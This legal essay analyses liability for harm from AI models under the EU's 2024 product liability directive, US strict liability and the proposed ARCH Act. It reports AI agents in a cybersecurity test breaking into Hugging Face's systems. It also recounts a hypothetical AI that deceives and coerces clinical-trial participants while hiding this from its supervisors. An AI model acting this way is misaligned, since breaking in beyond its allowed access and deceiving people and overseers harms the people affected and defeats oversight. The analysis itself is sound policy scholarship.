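The British statute that implemented the directive referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission thought this reintroduced a negligence standard, and sued. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the case because British judges could still interpret the statute in line with the directive. The court explained that, under the directive, the defence fails if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible when the product went into circulation would have revealed the defect, regardless of the industry's usual practices or what the producer knew.

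Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court, used a study by a researcher in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a journal that never left the region, as an example of inaccessible knowledge. But he thought even one accessible dissenting opinion could defeat the defence, because isolated opinions sometimes turn out to be right.

This test is stricter than negligence. Choi's reasonable modeller could wait for a new elicitation method to become established in practice, whereas a producer relying on the defence must take account of the method as soon as it is accessible. However, a few AI companies hold much of the most advanced knowledge about large models and do not publish all of it. Like the Manchurian study, a rival's unpublished discovery exists but is not accessible to the developer. The test is therefore less demanding for AI than "most advanced" suggests, although a developer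 cannot claim that its own unpublished results were inaccessible.

*A v National Blood Authority* (2001) concerned more than 100 people in England who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Producers and doctors knew that a small percentage of donated blood carried the infection, but when some of these patients were infected, there was no test that could identify the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton rejected the defence. He held that a producer supplies its products at its own risk once it knows, or could learn from accessible information, that some of them have a particular defect.

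Two years earlier, an Amsterdam court had reached the opposite result. A patient had caught HIV from blood whose donor had been infected too recently for any test to detect the virus, and the court excused the supplier. Burton considered that decision but did not follow it. His interpretation fits the purpose of the directive better, because a supplier that knows roughly how many patients it will infect can insure against the cost or include it in the price.

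### A new danger, or a known danger in a new model

The defence can succeed if an emergent capability is a kind of danger that science has never encountered. The case for it is weaker if the danger is of a known kind, like hepatitis in a bag of blood, and nobody has yet found it in this particular model.

Hacking by AI models is now a known danger. AI agents have broken into a real company's systems, and every competent developer knows that its next model may be better at hacking than its last. On Burton's reasoning, the developer releases that model at its own risk, even if no existing test could have revealed its hacking ability. Emergent misalignment was not a known danger until 2025, so the defence could protect a developer that published a model in 2023 but not one that publishes a model today.

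The comparison with blood is imperfect. The blood suppliers had an estimate of the infection rate, while the developer of a single new model has no equivalent estimate. Every copy of a model also has the same abilities, so there is no normal copy to compare with a faulty one. An emergent capability is therefore more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect.

That distinction could help developers in Germany. In an expert opinion for the German parliament, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, Wagner (2026) explains that the Federal Court of Justice allows the defence for defects in design or instructions but not in manufacturing. In the leading case, from 1995, the manufacturer was liable for a mineral water bottle that exploded, even though quality control can't catch every damaged bottle.

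The court's description of the danger matters here as much as it does in negligence. If knowing that "AI models may turn out to be dangerous" were enough to defeat the defence, no AI developer could ever use it. A sensible limit would be to count only knowledge from which a producer could work out what to look for. Knowing that neural networks are unpredictable would not count, because a developer could not work out from that what to test. The blood suppliers knew about the disease, how it spread and roughly how common it was. Similarly, a developer that has read about emergent misalignment knows that it should fine-tune copies of its model on narrow data and look for broad misbehaviour.

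### Software, learning and proof in the 2024 directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that first reach the EU market or enter service there after 8 December 2026. Earlier products remain under the old rules, and lawyers never agreed whether those rules covered software. The new directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product, and it applies whether customers install a model or use it over the internet.

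A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning or acquire new features after release. This provision fits most large language models poorly, because their weights stay fixed between versions. They more often gain abilities from new tools, as in Case A. Courts must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with this one, so foreseeability still matters even though liability does not require fault.

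According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Claimants will rely on this passage, but a preamble only helps judges interpret the binding articles. The passage explains what counts as a defect and does not remove the development-risk defence, which the legislators deliberately kept.

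The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test records. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions and, if that fails, can still use the development-risk defence.

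### Control, updates and modification

Article 11(1)(e) of the 2024 directive excuses a producer that proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under the 1985 directive, the relevant state of knowledge was that on the day the product went into circulation. The 2024 directive also refers to the period in which the product remained under the manufacturer's control.

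The German government's bill to implement the directive, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), explains that if the manufacturer still controls the product when the injury happens, the court considers what science could have revealed by then. The manufacturer must therefore keep up with research after release and correct the defects that new research makes discoverable. France once had a similar rule, which denied the defence to producers that failed to act after a defect came to light. In 2002 the Court of Justice ruled that the old directive did not permit the rule.

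A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it authorises or consents to someone else's changes. A company that hosts a model clearly has control, but it is much less clear whether a company that has published the weights does. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a court might or might not treat that as an ability to supply updates. If a court does not, the defence is judged by the scientific knowledge available on the day of publication, so a developer that publishes its weights would be better protected than one that hosts the model. Wendehorst (2026), in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, calls the definition of control one of the directive's weak points and doubts that it is adequate for the role the German bill gives it.

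A producer can also usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. This defence fails if the defect came from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and the producer controlled that cause. A developer that hosts a model therefore gains little by arguing that a dangerous ability appeared only after release.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes its manufacturer under Article 8. If product safety rules define a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, the change must create or increase a danger and alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. A developer that carefully records in its risk assessment how others might fine-tune its model could therefore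 remain the only manufacturer, because their changes may not count as substantial.

### Which states keep the defence

The 2024 directive generally forbids member states from having stricter or more lenient rules than its own, but Article 18 makes an exception for the development-risk defence. A state that already excludes the defence may continue to do so if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A state that wants a new exclusion must confine it to specific categories of products and show that it is proportionate and serves the public interest. The state must also wait up to six months while the Commission considers the proposal.

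Few states want to drop the defence. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from June, found that the Czech, Danish, Dutch and Swedish drafts all kept it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), another firm's survey from late summer, reported that Finland would continue to exclude the defence altogether, Hungary would limit it for medicines, and Germany would keep it except for genetic engineering. Neither survey mentions a state planning an exclusion for AI. Luxembourg, which excluded the defence under the old directive, had made no known public progress on transposing the new one.

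Most states were also late with their laws. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Germany followed in October. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that no government bill was before the Austrian parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline. The delay matters because a private person can't normally enforce a directive against a company. Until a state passes its law, an injured person must either rely on existing national rules, which judges have to interpret in line with the directive as far as they can, or seek damages from the state for missing the deadline.

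### What the directive leaves out

Under the 2024 directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes, and companies cannot claim for their own losses. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

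Information may also fall outside the directive. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper's health column advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt. The Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was a service. Wagner argues that the same is true under the new directive if a chatbot gives the advice, since the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product.

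That result is not inevitable, because a chatbot's software produces the advice itself, whereas the newspaper only printed advice that a columnist had written. The preamble's exclusion seems meant for the content of files such as e-books, and it fits poorly with the passage on unexpected behaviour. The Court of Justice will probably have to settle the point.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill some of these gaps. It would have left each country's fault-based law in place but given claimants access to evidence and certain presumptions about causation. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Wagner thinks the Commission was right to withdraw it, and considers ordinary tort law the proper way to protect privacy and reputation from AI systems.

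Some members of the European Parliament disagree. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a law to also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

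Van Sparrentak's proposal addresses a gap in the 2024 directive, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. If an unreleased model escapes from a test in California and injures someone in Europe, that person would probably have to sue for negligence.

### State-of-the-art law in the United States

American lawyers call this the "state of the art" defence. New Jersey's supreme court rejected it in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), where asbestos companies argued that nobody had known of the danger when they sold their products. The court treated them as if they had known. It reasoned that the companies could spread the cost among their customers and that liability would give them more reason to invest in safety research. It also wanted to spare juries from having to decide what scientists could have discovered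 decades earlier.

Two years later, the same court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), an antibiotic had turned a child's teeth grey, and the court allowed the manufacturer to argue that it couldn't have known of the danger in time to warn. The manufacturer had to prove this, as it would under the European defence.

In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), California's supreme court also accepted state-of-the-art evidence. It limited strict liability for failing to warn to risks that were known or knowable from the "generally recognized and prevailing best" scientific knowledge of the time. This test is more lenient than the European one, because an isolated but accessible warning might not be generally recognised.

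The American Law Institute went further in its 1998 restatement of product liability law. Under section 2, a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm", and manufacturers need only warn of foreseeable risks. The claimant must prove that the risk was foreseeable. A manufacturer must still know what reasonable testing would have revealed, but the institute's commentary excludes liability for risks that nobody could have foreseen, such as an unexpected reaction to a new drug.

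In American law, a claimant must prove foreseeability for a design defect but not for a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from the intended design. A harmful emergent capability would probably count as a design defect because it is present in every copy of the model, whereas the usual manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item that the others do not share. A claimant could argue that no developer intends its model to attack hospitals, so a model that does so departs from its design, but this is probably wrong for the same reason. American law therefore gives developers at least as much protection as the European defence, and usually makes the claimant prove foreseeability.

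### Is the defence fair, and is it needed?

Supporters of the defence argue that it is unfair to hold a producer liable for a danger beyond current scientific knowledge, because the producer cannot test for it, design it out or warn about it. But the victim could not foresee the danger either, and did not profit from the product. Nor is it enough to say that careful producers should not have to pay, because the directive routinely makes them pay for other defects. The best reason to treat undiscoverable defects differently is that the producer could in principle have found and fixed any other defect, but could have avoided the harm from an undiscoverable one only by not selling the product. That option deserves more attention for AI developers than for most producers, because they can delay a release or limit it to a few users while they learn more.

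Insurers prefer risks they can estimate from past claims, and unknown dangers have no claims history. A 2004 study for the European Commission by the Italian research institute Fondazione Rosselli supported the defence partly for this reason, concluding that companies in high-risk industries would struggle to find reasonable insurance without it. Yet Finland and Luxembourg have managed without the defence for more than 30 years, and German drug companies have had to carry cover for undiscoverable dangers since the 1970s. German law caps the damages these companies pay, which suggests that a cap could solve the insurance problem at less cost to victims than a complete defence.

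Liability caps would be harder to set for AI, because one model can injure people in many countries in the same week. But the disasters that worry insurers most, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, are already known kinds of danger, so a strictly interpreted defence would not excuse developers for them.

The argument from innovation is that the first company to try a new technology should not have to compensate the victims of accidents that teach everyone about its risks. Critics reply that the defence leaves the victims to bear those losses instead. Wagner provides some evidence that the dispute matters less than either side thinks. In 40 years, no German producer is known to have escaped liability by using the defence, so it has left no significant gap in compensation. But that also makes it hard to see how the defence has protected much innovation, except perhaps by reassuring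 companies and their insurers. This history comes mainly from products that are much better understood than AI models, and AI developers would have more opportunities to use the defence.

Germany's exception for genetic engineering is one of the strongest arguments against the defence. The government justified the bill on the grounds that genetic engineering can cause damage nobody could have foreseen during development, and that injured people should still be able to claim for it. The same reasoning seems to apply to neural networks that acquire abilities nobody trained them to have. Wagner replies that there is no reason to extend the exception, and that any stricter rule should apply to every manufacturer. This answers critics who want to single out AI, but it does not explain why Germany should treat genetic engineering differently.

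In 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission argued that a producer should not have the defence if it could predict that its technology would develop in unforeseen ways, because it knew that something unexpected would happen, even if it did not know what. This is another form of Abungu's argument about unpredictability, and it has the same difficulty. Every developer of a large model knows that the model may have undiscovered abilities, so the experts' rule would abolish the defence for the whole industry. That may be good policy, but it amounts to strict liability, and the EU's legislators kept the defence five years later with no exception for AI.

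The defence is easiest to justify if courts follow *A v National Blood Authority*. It would then excuse only the first appearance of a new kind of danger, such as emergent misalignment before 2025, and developers would be liable for every later case. If courts instead ask whether any test could have revealed the defect in the particular model, developers will escape liability much more often and may have less reason to improve their tests.

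### Applying the directive to the three cases

In Case A, someone used a model's undetected hacking ability to attack a hospital, and a patient died. If the model reached the EU market after 8 December 2026, the patient's family could claim for the death. The hospital could not recover its own losses under the directive.

The family's main difficulty would be proving a defect. A kitchen knife is not defective just because someone can use it to commit murder. The family would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect a widely available model to refuse to help attack hospitals. That expectation seems reasonable, especially if competing models refuse. If the court agreed, Article 13 would not allow it to reduce the developer's liability on the ground that the attacker's crime contributed to the harm.

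The development-risk defence would then probably fail, since AI-assisted hacking is a known danger. It could fail even in a court that followed the Amsterdam decision. If the developer hosted the model, the court would consider what science could reveal by the day of the attack, and by then users had already brought out the ability with new tools. Unlike negligence, the defence would not allow the developer a reasonable time to respond to users' reports. If the developer had published the weights and no longer controlled the model, its clean test results would matter much more, but only in a court that asked whether anyone could have found the defect in this particular model.

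The family might do better to sue the company that made the hospital's software. According to the reasons given for the German bill, a security flaw that outsiders can exploit may itself make a product defective.

In Case B, a stranger fine-tuned a published model on narrow data, and a user followed its dangerous advice. If Wagner is right that chatbot advice is not a product, the directive does not apply. Otherwise, the stranger is probably the manufacturer of the modified model, but only if they supplied it in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gave it away would not be liable.

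The directive also does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model purely for research would probably be exempt, but a company that publishes one to attract customers probably would not, even if it charges nothing, because the directive treats free supply in the course of business as commercial. Januschewsky tentatively concludes the same about free tools on a company's website. A model might also not count as open-source if its licence restricts how people may use or modify the weights.

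If the original developer is a company, it will argue that the defect arose only when the stranger fine-tuned the model. The claimant can reply that the licence expressly allowed fine-tuning, so the developer consented to the change and had control over it. According to the German bill's reasons, a manufacturer does not gain control merely by making it technically possible for others to connect components to its product. An express licence to modify goes further, but it would be surprising if such a licence made a developer responsible for everything that strangers do with its model. The developer should usually win this argument. If it loses, the development-risk defence will not protect it, because researchers have known about emergent misalignment since 2025.

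In Case C, the developer saw the dangerous behaviour twice in 10,000 test runs and released the model anyway. It has no development-risk defence because it had discovered the defect before release. The claimant could ask the court to order disclosure of the test records. On the figures used earlier, the behaviour is expected to cause $7.3 million of injuries a year. In a negligence claim, the developer could avoid paying by showing that a filter would have cost, say, $20 million a year. If a court held the model defective under the directive, the developer would have to compensate the victims whatever the filter cost.

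The price of the filter could still affect whether the model is defective. Burton thought the difficulty of avoiding a danger was irrelevant to defectiveness, but in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, another English judge was willing to consider it. The developer in Case C would have to argue that people are not entitled to expect a model without this behaviour, even though the developer knew about the behaviour and they did not.

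## The case for strict liability

The 2024 directive frees claimants from proving fault, but they still have to prove that the product was defective. Some lawyers would drop that requirement too. Under their rule, the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) would pay for the harm the model caused, even if the developer had tested it carefully and nobody could identify a defect.

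The moral argument is that a company that exposes strangers to an unusual danger for its own profit should bear the resulting losses. American courts already treat people who blast rock or keep tigers this way. Strict liability would also help people injured by an emergent capability, because it removes much, but not all, of the argument about what the developer should have foreseen.

### Two tests for an abnormally dangerous activity

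The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired engineers to build a reservoir. It stood above disused mine shafts that he did not know about, and the water burst through them and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The House of Lords made Rylands pay, although he had not been careless himself. Under the rule from the case, anyone who puts land to an unusual use by collecting something dangerous there is liable for the damage if it escapes.

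American judges turned this into a rule about abnormally dangerous activities. Section 520 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors for judges to weigh: the degree of risk, the likely gravity of the harm, whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

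Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* has a simpler test. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The institute deliberately dropped the activity's value to the community as a factor. Many state courts still use the older list of factors.

Law professor Gabriel Weil explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that whether an activity is abnormally dangerous is a question of law, so a judge decides it. If a state's highest court ruled that training frontier models is abnormally dangerous, later claimants in that state would not have to argue the point again.

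### Applying the tests to frontier models

The degree of risk became harder for developers to dispute in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test and that roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in. The gravity of the possible harm is easier to establish, since developers themselves have warned of attacks on infrastructure and of engineered diseases. A judge can find a risk highly significant when the harm is unlikely but would be enormous.

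It is less clear that the risk would remain even if developers took reasonable care. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that safeguards against hacking are bound to be imperfect, because models accept free-form requests and the field changes quickly. But Porcaro also calls the OpenAI incident a perfect example, and describes it as a test with few safeguards. If that description is right, the incident is a better example of negligence. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability for a large toxic chemical leak from a railway tank car, because ordinary care would have prevented it. A claimant seeking strict liability against an AI developer would need evidence that agents can escape even from well-designed tests, or that safeguards can fail even when the developer has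 done everything reasonable.

Section 20 creates a further difficulty for claims about misuse. The judge must consider the risk that remains when *everyone* takes reasonable care, and a criminal who attacks a hospital is not doing so. Read literally, the test excludes a model that helps a hacker but covers a misaligned model that causes harm even though its developer and users all took reasonable care.

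Two of the older factors, location and value to the community, suit AI badly. A reservoir may be safe in one valley and dangerous in another, but a model can do damage wherever it has a connection. Henson would therefore abolish the location factor for AI (*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, 2024). The value factor would usually help the developer, because many people find general-purpose models useful.

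### Common use, software and sellers

Common use defeats a claim under section 20, and developers will say that AI is in common use. Plaintiffs can reply that only a few companies train frontier models, even though millions of people use chatbots. The institute's commentary on section 520 similarly distinguishes the gas in household pipes, which is an ordinary danger, from the gas in a large storage tank. This reply is strong when a model causes harm during training or testing, but weaker after release, because the danger then reaches people through the same chatbots that everyone uses.

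A more radical reply is that common use should not matter. Shavell, in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), argues that requiring an activity to be uncommon exempts dangerous activities merely because many people engage in them, and that the first *Restatement* appears to have invented this requirement. Henson would also drop it for AI. Their argument for changing the law is good, but a trial judge in a state that follows section 20 could not adopt it.

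Strict liability grew out of cases about floods and explosions, and it fits software awkwardly. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for injuries and property damage, not stolen data or financial loss. That excludes many cyberattacks, but not one that injures a patient by shutting down a ventilator.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* raises a more serious problem. Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to companies that sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them. In *Delahanty v. Hinckley* (1989), a police officer wounded in the attempt to assassinate President Reagan sued the gun's manufacturer. The District of Columbia's highest court rejected the claim because selling the gun had not itself injured anyone.

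A developer that hosts its model, however, runs it on its own servers each time a customer sends a request, so it resembles a contractor that blasts rock to order more than a gunmaker or a shop that sells dynamite. A developer that publishes the weights is much more like the shop. As under the 2024 directive, the developer with less control over its model would then have the better defence.

Strict liability fits best when a model causes harm before release. The developer is then the one carrying out the dangerous activity, and the injured person may have had nothing to do with it, just as Fletcher had nothing to do with the reservoir that flooded his coal mine. But the Hugging Face break-in, the obvious example, apparently caused no physical harm.

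### Foreseeability inside strict liability

Section 20 requires a foreseeable risk, so a danger that nobody could have foreseen does not make an activity abnormally dangerous, however severe the harm. Section 520 does not use the word "foreseeable", but a judge would struggle to find a high degree of risk in work that nobody had reason to think dangerous.

English law has a similar limit. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993), a tannery had spilled small amounts of solvent on its floor for years. The solvent seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole more than a mile away, and the company sued. Lord Goff, giving the leading judgment in the House of Lords, held that the rule in *Rylands* applies only if the defendant could have foreseen damage of the relevant type. Nobody at the tannery could have foreseen that the spills would pollute the water supply,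 so the tannery won.

The water company also argued that the tannery should be liable because the solvent was still spreading after people had learned of the danger. Lord Goff rejected this because the solvent was by then beyond the tannery's control. A developer that had published a model's weights could likewise argue that the model was beyond its control by the time researchers discovered a danger.

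American courts also limit the kinds of harm the rule covers. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), blasting frightened the mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. Washington's supreme court held that the company was not strictly liable, because the harm did not come from the flying debris or violent vibration that make blasting abnormally dangerous. By the same reasoning, if training frontier models is abnormally dangerous because of the risk of cyberattacks and engineered diseases, a developer would not be strictly liable for a chatbot's bad advice about a loan.

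Strict liability still changes the dispute greatly. In negligence, the parties argue about what a developer should have discovered about a particular model and which precautions were worth their cost. Under section 20, the claimant needs to show only that this kind of work was known to risk this kind of harm. A developer with excellent tests and clean results would lose if its model then carried out a cyberattack without being instructed to, but would win if the kind of harm was completely new, as emergent misalignment would have been in 2023. *A v National Blood Authority* leads to a similar result under the development-risk defence, although there the producer must prove that the danger was undiscoverable.

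Strict liability would therefore not make developers pay for all harm regardless of whether it was foreseen. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, would make them pay only for foreseeable harms that result from whatever makes the work so dangerous. Henson supports strict liability partly because AI is so unpredictable that its harms are almost impossible to foresee. Taken literally, that argument would defeat a claim under section 20. A better version of the argument is that developers can foresee the kinds of harm but not which model will cause them, or when.

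### Weil's argument and near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, starts from the idea of a negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The price of an AI service does not include the risk to strangers, so the developer has too little reason to reduce it. Weil considers taxing the risk, as governments tax pollution, but concludes that nobody can measure how much a particular decision by an AI company adds to it. After an injury, however, a court can often trace the harm to a particular system and make the developer pay.

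Weil thinks negligence is too narrow. When a driver hits someone, the court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or the car was needlessly large. Weil argues that a developer that runs all the standard tests would likewise probably avoid liability when someone defeats its safeguards, even if its engineers expected that to happen. This understates the reach of negligence, because a company that knows its safeguards will fail has foreseen the harm, and a jury could find the release careless. Weil's stronger point is that courts don't consider whether the trip itself was worth the danger.

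Strict liability alone is not enough for the largest disasters. Weil told the AXRP podcast that insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, and a company that is already bankrupt loses nothing more if the damage doubles. After a large enough catastrophe, there might be no working court to hear the case. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios like these.

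The proposed solution is to use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to charge developers for such risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion), which is split among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives another $20 million.

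Weil would have the jury quantify foreseeability by estimating the risk that the developer should have recognised when it deployed the system. The jury would use the accident as evidence, but would not assume that a disaster had been likely all along. A finding of 0.02% instead of 0.2% would cut the punitive award from $2 billion to $200 million, and experts disagree about such risks by much more than a factor of ten. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and have to do it before anything has gone wrong. Juries would not need to be precise as long as their errors did not consistently favour one side.

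Existing law is a bigger obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court has discouraged awards of ten or more times the compensation. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Weil wants to charge the developer for harm that strangers might have suffered, which seems even harder to justify under that decision. Weil says state courts or legislatures could change the rules on malice, but they cannot override the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Constitution.

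The scheme also depends on enough near misses occurring. If 1,000 smaller accidents occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the biggest loss a company can insure, but if only ten occur, the damages can cover a catastrophe only ten times larger than that loss. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would produce no near misses.

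In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil remains dissatisfied with the existing rules and calls for changes that would make AI companies liable for both the conduct of their systems and catastrophic risks.

### Henson's comparison with nuclear power

Henson's model is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because private companies could not get enough insurance to build nuclear power stations. Each operator must buy insurance for its own plant. If an accident costs more than that policy covers, every licensed operator in the country pays a share of the rest, up to a limit. After an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators give up their usual defences, and victims need to prove only that the accident caused their losses. In return, the Act caps the industry's liability.

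Henson would combine strict liability for some uses of AI with a cap and a two-layer insurance scheme similar to the one for nuclear power. The comparison rests on the creators of both technologies having admitted that they did not fully understand the harm they might do. It also suggests that developers need to foresee the kind of harm but not its probability. In 1957 nobody could calculate the chance of a serious reactor accident, but everyone knew that one would release radiation. AI developers are in much the same position with cyberattacks, but not with dangers that no one has yet imagined.

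Henson's main example is less persuasive. It is a tool that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, and it favoured white patients over Black patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that one such tool was biased because it predicted what patients would cost rather than how ill they were, and that choosing a better target for it to predict removed most of the bias. Reasonable care could therefore have prevented most of the harm, so negligence seems the more suitable claim.

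Weil rejects the nuclear model because it caps liability, which would leave the public to bear the risks that most need controlling. Engineers also know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to guarantee the safety of an arbitrarily capable AI system. Henson gives more weight to paying victims quickly while letting the industry grow, and a cap is easier to accept if that is the aim.

### Proposals limited to certain harms or systems

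On 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked a US Senate subcommittee to consider strict liability for AI agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. According to Liu, Ohm said that criminal laws on hacking usually require human intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes a version that would cover both developers and businesses that deploy agents, but only for death or serious injury connected with a cyber incident.

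Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, told the hearing that the people who make a product should answer for the damage, but was planning a much narrower bill that would hold AI companies liable only for reckless design. Even Ohm's rule might not have applied to the break-in that prompted the hearing, because nobody was hurt and the stolen data that Porcaro describes consisted of answers to a test.

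In an earlier statement to the Senate, Mackenzie Arnold also proposed strict liability for a short list of harms: attacks on critical infrastructure, and injuries from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. With a list like this, lawmakers identify the dangers in advance, so a court no longer has to decide whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. But someone injured by a danger missing from the list has to rely on another rule.

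Andrea Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems. A single operator would be liable to the victim, who would not have to work out which of several companies caused the harm. Bertolini also wants a common European rule so that each country does not create its own. However, the EU's AI Act mostly classifies systems as high-risk by their purpose, such as selecting job applicants. A general-purpose model with an unexpected ability to hack would not necessarily count as high-risk, and the liable operator might not be the company that trained it.

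### The ARCH Act

Lord Goff thought that Parliament, rather than the courts, should usually decide which dangerous operations carry strict liability. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would have American state legislatures make that decision for frontier AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published this model bill in July 2026. Section 5 would classify developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity, so claimants would not need to address the arguments about common use and sellers.

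The Act applies only to catastrophic harm, which it defines as any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths and injuries can come from one event or build up over twelve months, and can involve several models from the same developer, so a hundred unconnected deaths in a year could be enough.

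Under the draft, only a frontier AI developer can be liable. A frontier AI developer is a company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and that develops or controls a frontier model. The draft puts the figure in square brackets, so each state could choose its own. A frontier model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought and to cause catastrophic harm.

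The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes the bill as applying its computing threshold to models, but the bill applies it to developers. Under the bill's wording, a company that has once trained a very large model would also be liable for its smaller ones, while a company that has never done so would be exempt, however dangerous its model.

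The bill addresses emergent capabilities most clearly in section 4, which bars a developer from defending itself by arguing that its model "acted unexpectedly", acted autonomously or went against its design. The definition of a frontier model has a similar effect because it depends on what the model can do, whether or not anyone knew it could. If a model causes a catastrophe, its developer can hardly deny that the model had that capability.

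Liability extends along what the bill calls the chain of development. If one frontier developer trains a base model and another substantially fine-tunes it, victims can recover the full amount from either, and the companies can then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm. The bill exempts universities, ordinary users and businesses that only deploy the model, though they can still be liable under other laws. A developer also falls outside the chain if its contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause. American courts often use foreseeability to decide proximate cause, so a developer could argue on that point that the harm was unforeseeable.

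The provision on open weights explicitly makes foreseeability a condition of liability again. A developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of the model, or of a model derived from it, within five years of release. This is a sensible compromise, because the developer cannot supervise strangers or recall the copies. But a developer that hosts its model could be liable for an unforeseeable catastrophe while one that publishes the weights would not be, which the drafters may not have intended. The general rule in section 5(b) covers all catastrophic harm from a frontier model, and the bill has no provision on how the two rules fit together.

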